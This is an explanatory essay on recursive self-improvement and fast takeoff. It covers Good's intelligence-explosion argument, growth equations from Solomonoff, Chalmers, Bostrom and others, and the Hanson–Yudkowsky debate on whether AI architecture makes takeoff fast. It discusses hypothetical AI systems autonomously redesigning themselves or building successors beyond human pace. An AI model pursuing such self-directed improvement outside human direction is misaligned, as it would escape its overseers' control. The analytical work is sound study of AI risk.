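# Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff: what the formal models say about AI architecture

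## What do recursive self-improvement, takeoff and architecture mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to the next ones. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more. Recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation of how a fast takeoff might happen. The speed of takeoff may depend on the AI's architecture, meaning the design of its computing parts and their connections, especially the design of its neural network.

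### Good's argument

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Written out in steps, his argument runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any human can.
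3. So it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of the process, notes that Good left step 4 implicit. The gap in his argument is between steps 4 and 5, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose the first machine beats its makers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The series never stops, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Or suppose each machine is 10 percent better than the last but takes twice as long to design, with the first taking one year. Ten rounds then take 1,023 years and yield a machine about 2.6 times as good as the original. Good's argument therefore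 needs a further premise, that each gain makes the next one large enough and quick enough.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated part of that premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis covers the size of the gains but not their timing, and even the claim about size is open to doubt. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something it needs, such as computing power for experiments.

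A system can also become more capable without becoming better at making improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of improvement as an "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes, acting on a target. In the paper's notation, the new target is X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)), where I is the improver and Φ is the feedback it uses. A fixed improver can produce a series of better systems, but the process is recursive only if the improver itself gets better from round to round.

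On architecture, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading systems. He declined to guess what principles its machine-designed successors would use. The missing premise is about the size and timing of the successors' gains, and both may differ if those machines work on different principles.

### Several processes with one name

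Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps inventing it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. He had in mind a program that inspects its own workings and rewrites them. He also discussed which programming language would suit it, and noted that Lisp, the traditional language of AI, uses the same format for code and data, which makes self-modifying code easier to write. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines the term more narrowly as an AI that rewrites its own source code without human intervention.

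Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI would rapidly change its own cognitive architecture, and that superintelligence would arrive in weeks or hours. He offered these as cautious engineering assumptions, but he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

Today's language models do not fit the picture of a self-editing program well. Most of a model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a model would learn little about what those numbers do by reading its own source code. It can still help build another model, though. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that no system does this yet. An AI could meet that definition without understanding itself at all, for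 example by training a new network from scratch, as human engineers do.

In a looser sense, the term covers a research organisation whose AI tools keep improving. Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's piece, has called this the "prosaic" version, in contrast to the "maximalist" version, in which the AI works alone. In the prosaic version, people still choose the research directions and judge the results, and the tools they help build make them more productive at building the next ones.

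Two people who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may agree on every fact, because they define the term differently. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, collected examples: some people apply the term to any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and Anthropic only to full autonomy. If any feedback is enough, then almost every technology in history qualifies, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Full autonomy is a clearer test, but it doesn't establish whether the work speeds up, because a laboratory without people could slow down as ideas ran out and a half-automated one could accelerate.

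Cunningham and colleagues respond by dropping "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's contribution keeps raising the growth rate while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. Whether this occurs depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains fade. A clear advantage of this broad definition is that it leaves open whether the process is fast.

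The meanings of "slow" and "fast" have also changed. In 2001, Yudkowsky used "slow takeoff" to mean one that took months or years. By 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's usual rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval.

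### What an AI could change, and how long it takes

The durations below are orders of magnitude. A "round" runs from an AI's contribution to its use in a better system.

| Part | Example of a change | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model | An agent rewrites its own instructions | Seconds |
| Weights: the numbers that a network learns | A model writes worked solutions, and training reuses the correct ones | Hours to weeks |
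| Training method: the data, goals and code that produce the weights | A more efficient form of pretraining, the long first stage of training | Months |
| Network architecture | The Transformer, the design behind current frontier models | Months to train the new network |
| Chips | A better chip design; a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing process behind the most advanced chips | Years for a design; decades for a new process |

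The estimates for scaffolds, pretraining and lithography come from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which expresses scepticism about the fastest of these loops. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing its underlying model will probably improve somewhat and then stop.

A round of self-improvement takes longer than the edit to the code. With each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which its AI, Claude, must make code that trains a small model run faster without breaking it. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, since it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Even a real improvement to training code cannot produce a better model until someone has run the training,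 which takes months for frontier models.

This limit applies directly to changes of architecture. A network's weights are fitted to the architecture it was trained with, so a new architecture usually requires a new training run. A current AI that tries to change its own architecture therefore mostly ends up building a successor. Yudkowsky told designers to expect rapid, self-directed changes of cognitive architecture. Current systems can make such changes to their scaffolds, but hardly at all to their networks.

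Good architectural ideas are also rare. Anthropic cites the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for any given input) as examples of ideas that arrive years apart. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with architectures than with, for example, making a finished model cheaper to run, because testing an architecture costs so much more. Anthropic argues that most progress has instead come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at this work. Automating these small fixes could speed up progress overall if they account for most of it, but if progress stalls without an occasional new architecture, the wait for one could limit how fast AI improves.

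Improving hardware takes longer still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software because developers can use better software in AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. This is true of a new scaffold, but a new pretraining method takes longer to put to use. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the loops in the same order, with software the fastest and chip production, which needs new factories, the slowest.

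### The basic growth equation

Models of takeoff speed mostly set these parts aside and follow a single quantity. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that cost 700 units of computation in 2019 costs one unit in 2026, A has risen 700-fold, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues give for training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The simplest growth model is

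dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p sets how much past progress helps or hinders further progress, and it is an example of an elasticity: the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. With p = 0.5, raising A by 1 percent makes progress about 0.5 percent faster; with p = 1.5, about 1.5 percent faster. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes this exponent as r, a letter that other growth models use for something else.)

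Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1. Every case in the table starts at A = 1 with the same initial growth rate, k = 1 per year.

| p | A after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 5 years | After 9 years | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 12 | 30 | never |
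| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 | 8,100 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 1,024 | 10 billion | after 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | – | – | after 2 years |

The rows for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by about 5 percent after one year, which would be hard to detect in noisy measurements of AI progress. After nine years they differ by a factor of more than a million.

For p above 1, A becomes infinite at t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is its starting value. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the same formula in different symbols and notes that researchers who use such a model treat this date as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. Well before then, something the equation leaves out, such as a ceiling on how efficient algorithms can get, would have to limit growth.

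Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve, and singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date, assuming the model always held. In the equation above, every p greater than 1 gives both, which is why people often treat them as the same thing, but some other equations give super-exponential growth that is not singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A exceeds 6 after one year, 160 after two and a million after three, yet it is finite on every date. The same paper shows that growth cannot be singular if rounds of improvement can never get shorter than some minimum time.

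None of these terms measures takeoff speed. Multiplying k by ten makes the same curve run ten times as fast, whatever the value of p, so a decade of progress takes a year. Singular growth can also be slow. With p = 1.1 and an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, it takes a century to reach infinity. "Intelligence explosion" is now used for both fast growth and singular growth. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* it means that AI compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

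Efficiency is also a stand-in for intelligence, which was Good's subject. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* acknowledges that a model built on A describes an explosion of efficiency, or of cheap AI labour, and that there is no agreed scale for intelligence itself. The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

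The equation has no term for a scaffold, a network or a chip. A program that edits itself in seconds and a company that trains a new model twice a year can differ only in their values of k and p, and the equation doesn't specify how either value depends on the system's design. Does design affect how fast self-improvement runs, and do the models represent that effect?

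## What did the early mathematical models of an intelligence explosion assume?

### Computers that speed up their own designers

The best-known early model is about speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years because engineers keep working on them, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineers' work. The first doubling still takes two years. After it, the AI engineers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

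2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

In this model, speed exceeds every finite level within four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes the model to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

The AI in this scenario runs the same program on ever faster chips and never changes its own design. The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, and that everything else that goes into a new chip speeds up along with the thinking. The second assumption is harder to believe, because the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes, including manufacture.

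The model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually wrote down is a little different. What grows in it is the number of researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

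dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, money adds researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 per year, so that the original human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is p = 2 and growth is singular. If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. This takes about 11 years with R = 0.1 and about 21.5 years with R = 0.01, so a budget one hundredth the size makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

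Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought at least hundredfold growth was very likely in the 11-year case. He saw the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially as the weak point. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

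Here too the AI's design stays fixed, since the new researchers are copies of an already trained machine. Solomonoff did consider design in an afterthought to the paper. He expected one large machine to achieve much more than the same computing power divided among separate researchers, because its parts could share everything in full detail, while human colleagues have to talk. Such an architecture would make growth faster, but he left it out of the equations.

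### The choice of equation

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares many such models and shows how much their results depend on the choice of equation. For example, two models by the roboticist Hans Moravec differ only in who does the research. In both, X is the world's knowledge and computer speed is e^X. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, X grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers do the research instead, dX/dt = e^X, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec came to think the exponential link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but he found that X also reaches infinity at a finite date with a variety of weaker links.

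The inventor Ray Kurzweil got a milder result. In his model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to current knowledge multiplied by the supply of computing resources, which rises exponentially regardless of how much is known. Knowledge then grows as a double exponential, which is extremely fast but always finite. Sandberg sees no clear reason why the supply of computing should be independent of knowledge. If more knowledge also brought more computing, knowledge in Kurzweil's model would also become infinite in a finite time.

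A logistic model, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, instead grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at K, which might be the total stock of useful facts about nature. With only early data, it would be very hard to distinguish from a model without a ceiling.

For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth fell below the curve's rate after about 1970, and world population in 2026 is about eight billion. Something the equation left out had slowed growth decades before the predicted date, and the fit to earlier data gave no sign that this would happen.

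Sandberg's firmest conclusion is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Most of the equations in his survey describe knowledge, population or economic output rather than a mind that designs better minds.

### Speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter questions whether a speed explosion would be an intelligence explosion. He considers two programs that give the same output for every input, one faster than the other, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes from the inside. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of thought, and there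 may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about limited data.

Hutter prefers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version scores every agent between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. Intelligence therefore has an upper bound on this measure, which at face value rules out an intelligence explosion.

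Hutter did not think the upper bound on intelligence settled whether an explosion was possible. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to reach, and a faster machine cannot improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it is infeasible, so programs can keep getting closer to it. A small difference in score near the top might also decide which of two competing agents wins. The shape of the growth also depends on the scale used. If measured intelligence I approaches 1 in finite time, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity at the same time, even though the program is the same. Hutter doubted that humans are already near the top of his scale, but could not exclude it.

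In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to Hutter and other commentators, Chalmers agrees that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He argues that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be far beyond any human, whether we call the difference speed or intelligence. This is a good answer for the study of takeoff if the work is mostly thinking, because a being that must wait for experiments gains much less from speed.

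Chalmers's own argument starts with AI₁, the first AI more intelligent than its creators. Let δ be the difference in intelligence. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, AI₂ can do the same, and so on, then the series eventually reaches superintelligence. Each step depends on his proportionality thesis, that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers notes that the argument could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, returns diminish, or intelligent systems are not good designers.

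Chalmers notes that the thesis need not hold for every possible system, only for some type of system that keeps producing successors of its own type. He suggests "a subset of architectures" as an example. Architecture therefore matters to the argument, because the thesis could be true of one kind of design and false of another. But Chalmers offers no test for which designs qualify.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is also weak. His example is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns Turing's talent for design, and some of his contemporaries may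 have been more intelligent but lacked that talent. Chalmers had already conceded, in his reply to earlier critics, that he had no knockdown argument and that the outcome may depend largely on the structure of the space of possible minds.

Chalmers's timing depends on faster hardware. In his combined example, each machine needs two years of subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The series again ends after four years, but nearly all of the growth is in speed. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Reaching 100 times the starting intelligence takes 49 generations, and the last machine would have to be designed and built in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers says that physical limits would keep the process from continuing indefinitely.

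In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much cognitive ability a system gains by putting its cognitive work into better hardware or algorithms. He discussed what we might learn about it from human evolution, chess programs and Moore's law. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its return curves, so that historical evidence could count against some of them.

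### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same idea into a short formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is the amount of such effort that one more unit of intelligence (I) requires. When the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, the simplest assumption is that optimization power equals intelligence, O = I. How intelligence grows then depends only on R. In the table, I starts at 1 and time is in years.

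| Recalcitrance | Equation | Solution | I after 0.9 years | I after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: R = 1 | dI/dt = I | I = e^t (exponential) | 2.5 | 148 |
| Falling: R = 1/I | dI/dt = I² | I = 1/(1 − t) (singular) | 10 | – (infinite at 1 year) |
| Rising: R = I | dI/dt = 1 | I = 1 + t (linear) | 1.9 | 6 |

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman solves these three cases and shows that they are all versions of the basic growth equation, with p equal to 1, 2 and 0. If recalcitrance falls as any power of intelligence, however small, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises as any power of intelligence, growth is slower than exponential.

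Bostrom took the falling case seriously. Thorstad reports figures for a version that assumes that R = 1/I, that the system had been doubling in intelligence every 18 months under its human developers, and that its own effort at the start equals theirs. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. The argument for R = 1/I was based on Moore's law and progress in software. If a constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit halves.

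Architecture enters the formula almost only through recalcitrance. Suppose two systems are equally intelligent, but one is a program made of separate parts that it can edit and test in seconds, and the other is a neural network that needs months of retraining after a design change. The neural network should be much harder to improve. But R in the table depends only on I, so both systems get the same value unless the modeller chooses a different function for each, and the formula provides no basis for that choice.

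*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) writes optimization power as O = αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the system's contribution and β is that of outsiders. Architecture could also matter here through α, because a system that understands its own workings might turn more of its intelligence into improvements, but α is another free parameter.

Bostrom did discuss design in prose. Thorstad counts five reasons in the book for expecting low recalcitrance. Developers might simplify an emulated human brain to run faster, train a system on far more text, or give it better hardware. A single software insight might produce superintelligence, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 blog posts, or a system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but too limited to sustain an explosion, and says the other two restate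 the hope that one will happen. He is right that none of the five provides a curve for R.

### Does improvement get harder?

Benthall argues that recalcitrance must eventually become very high for at least one essential skill, prediction. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. It could improve itself by calculating its updates more accurately, until they are exact, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently change its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever it believes before seeing data. To get better data, it would have to interact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone cannot produce an explosion, and that attention should move to who has access to data and hardware.

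These limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far away they are. The computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which shows that systems can be far from such limits. His treatment of the prior also covers less than it appears to. In a neural network, part of the prior lies in the architecture, which makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Engineers improve architectures by training several candidates and comparing the results. An AI could do the same for a successor, although it would need data and computing power for the tests.

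An AI could also buy hardware. Hoffman models a system that divides its effort between earning money for hardware, H, and improving its own software, S, with intelligence equal to S^α × H^β. These exponents are unrelated to Benthall's α and β. If both are 0.6, doubling either software or hardware alone raises intelligence by only 52 percent, so each has diminishing returns. Doubling both multiplies intelligence by 2.3, and growth is singular. This result depends on hardware staying available at a steady price, the kind of outside condition Benthall had in mind.

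Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteen-fold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

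Diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent an explosion, however, because the number or speed of the researchers is also growing. The research effort behind Moore's law grew eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. If the researchers' speed also doubles each time, as in the four-year series, the doublings would take 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of 4. The total would be infinite only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point for growth models in general, showing that AI labour can grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

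That calculation treats chip progress as pure research, with no factories to build. Thorstad objects that this kind of assumption ignores bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not change, the whole process gets only ten times faster. If a tenth of the original two-year doubling time, about ten weeks, can never shrink, the doublings settle at one every ten weeks. With a bottleneck of this size, growth would no longer reach infinity in a finite time, but it would still be about a thousandfold every two years, which is a very rapid takeoff.

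Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's use of Moore's law, arguing that the historical record shows recalcitrance rising. The effort needed for each doubling did rise, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is the effort per unit. Research effort rose eighteen-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence had grown in step with transistor counts, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as steeply as Bostrom supposed.

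Thorstad's stronger point is that intelligence grew more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, recalcitrance was rising over the same period.

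Even this does not exclude singular growth. In Moravec's model, knowledge is also only the logarithm of computing speed, but it still reaches infinity because the amount of research done depends on the speed itself. The feedback depends on how much more research a system gets done when it becomes faster or better designed. Chess ratings and transistor counts do not measure this, but later growth models try to estimate it.

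## Why did some expect a new architecture to make takeoff fast?

Writers who thought an AI's design would determine the speed of takeoff mostly argued in prose. The best-known exchange took place in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether a single AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks.

### An optimizer that works on itself

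In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky sorted the causes of progress into levels. An engineer who designs a bridge uses knowledge, such as the laws of gravity. People gain that knowledge through methods such as science. The brain's algorithms for learning and reasoning produced those methods, and evolution produced the algorithms. Farming and science both made later progress faster, but the brain's design stayed roughly the same.

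Unlike a human engineer, an AI could work on its own design. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it installs the new one, then in Yudkowsky's terms the lowest level has become the highest, because the AI now does everything with a better memory, including designing algorithms.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. A bondholder who spends the interest receives a total of y = mt, which grows linearly. If the bondholder reinvests it, the total follows dy/dt = my and grows exponentially. More generally, Yudkowsky took the curve that a constant optimizer would follow, y = F(t), and replaced elapsed time with accumulated progress to get dy/dt = F(y). The solutions below start at y = 1, except the last, which starts at y = 0.

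| Constant optimizer | Optimizer that feeds on its own output | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| y = t | dy/dt = y | y = e^t (exponential) |
| y = t² | dy/dt = y² | y = 1/(1 − t) (singular) |
| y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | y = −ln(1 − t) (singular) |

He did not think that solving such equations could describe a real AI. He drew the qualitative conclusion that a process that feeds on itself should either peter out or "go FOOM", his word for an explosion that takes weeks or hours. His examples of petering out included a compiler that optimizes its own code, which gets faster once and then stops, and EURISKO, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled. He argued that an AI would improve at a pace people find familiar only if its returns diminished in exactly the right way, which he thought very unlikely.

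The mathematics doesn't force a choice between stalling and exploding. If a constant optimizer would follow y = √t, feeding the curve back gives dy/dt = √y, which is the basic growth equation with p = 0.5. Growth then does neither, and the same is true for every exponent between 0 and 1, which is a wide range. A commenter on Yudkowsky's next post, *Hard Takeoff*, raised the simpler problem that m can have any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast takeoff from slow until someone estimates m.

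In that post, Yudkowsky said that to explode, an AI would have to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook, because editing its own source code would not be enough. He expected this ability, and with it the jump, to come at about the time the AI's architecture could handle whatever humans can handle. An AI just short of that point might reach it with more hardware, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

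Yudkowsky also wrote that no mathematics could predict the trajectory, because recursion would amplify every bottleneck and insight. The commenter Phil Goetz asked how he could then rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that we can know a target is small without being able to predict the arrow's path, and that few of the speeds at which an AI might improve itself are close to human speeds. Goetz answered that the AI would start at a human speed, because people would do all the early work. This is a strong answer because it means the starting speed is not drawn at random from all the possible speeds.

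Yudkowsky came closest to a formal model in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the same month. He suggested testing whether a feedback loop is strong by giving a system a large amount of its own product and seeing how much faster it goes. He imagined handing Intel's engineers computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, and guessed that the doubling time for chips would fall from eighteen months to about seventeen. Doubling every eighteen months makes computers about 100 times as powerful in ten years, so his guess implies an elasticity of only about 0.01. If the engineers were software running on the chips, with equally fast robots, then chips 64 times as fast would make progress 64 times as fast. That elasticity of 1 leads to dy/dt = e^y, the same equation as Moravec's.

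Hanson objected in the comments that the model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models, and that loops of mutually reinforcing factors often fail to produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky himself said the model "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem" because it contains faster minds but no better ones. He believed that better-designed minds do not scale like faster or more numerous ones, since a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity but cannot do in four years what a human does in one. He never put this premise about architecture into an equation in these posts.

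Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, luzr, challenged the premise that an AI could redesign itself at will. luzr wrote that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimized, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that the AI might not understand. This describes today's neural networks well. luzr thought such an AI could still build a better successor, "but the 'self' part might not work".

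Yudkowsky's view would gain support if an AI changed its own learning algorithm and each change made the next one larger or quicker. So far, AI systems have taken over a growing part of AI research, while progress has continued on a scale of months without stalling or exploding. This is evidence against his claim that self-improvement would probably do one or the other. It is weaker evidence against a later explosion, because he tied the explosion to AI that could also do the theoretical work.

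### Many small tools

Hanson thought that a mind's abilities come mostly from what it has accumulated. According to Sotala's summary of the debate, he used "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" for its small modular ones, such as facts and routines. He used New York as an analogy. A planner could easily build a new city elsewhere with better roads, pipes and subways, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value comes from what it contains.

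In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Larger chunks let one team get further ahead. Suppose AI could become a thousand times better at research. If the gain consists of 72 separate improvements of 10 percent each, a team five improvements behind trails by a factor of 1.6. If it comes from a single insight, a team without that insight trails by a factor of 1,000.

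Hanson expected progress in AI to come in small chunks. Studies of innovation in other fields find that most of the value comes from many small steps. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures usually rearrange old ones, and most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson thinks intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general.

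Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human species. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he says that humans outcompete other animals "by virtue of architecture", since a species without that architecture can't catch up however much time it has. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain areas, so the difference may be small. He compared having most of the architecture to dialling 90 percent of his phone number correctly, which does not reach someone who is 90 percent like him.

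Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture. Culture brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it, and several modest changes to the brain, along with free hands, could have carried humans over that threshold. Both accounts fit human evolution, the only case available. But Yudkowsky also argued, without relying on the comparison with chimpanzees, that even if content is what matters, a better architecture might learn it much faster. If so, whoever had the better design would soon lead in content as well.

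Later developments in AI counted against part of each position. In 2008, Hanson defended Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected AI to use Cyc's database well before it could use ordinary human writing. The opposite happened. Language models learned from ordinary writing, using a general architecture that fits in a few pages of code.

On the other hand, a trained model differs from an untrained one mostly in its weights, which it learned from an enormous amount of human text. Google published the Transformer in 2017 and rival companies built on it, so the most important architectural advance of the period gave no company a lasting monopoly. Anthropic's view that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks also sounds much closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's.

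Yudkowsky accepted some of this in 2021. In an exchange with Ngo, he called GPT-3, the 2020 language model, "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had come close to predicting its abilities. But he still doubted that simply scaling the same architecture to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size, would give human-equivalent performance. Models descended from that design, with changes to both architecture and training, have since become good enough at AI research to make his doubt look much weaker.

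Yudkowsky also expected AIs with different designs to find it very hard to exchange what they had learned, which would help one system pull ahead on its own. Hanson disagreed, expecting common standards to emerge. Developers seldom join two language models together, and one commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, suggests this is because the models learn from such similar text that there is little to gain. But a developer can train one model on another's written answers even if their architectures differ. This passes on some of what the other has learned, which should reduce a leader's advantage.

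Neither man turned this disagreement into a growth model in these exchanges. Such a model would require a distribution of the sizes of possible improvements and a rate at which rivals copy them. The clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a single design change that put one laboratory far ahead and that rivals with similar hardware and data could not match for a year or more.

### A mediocre version comes first

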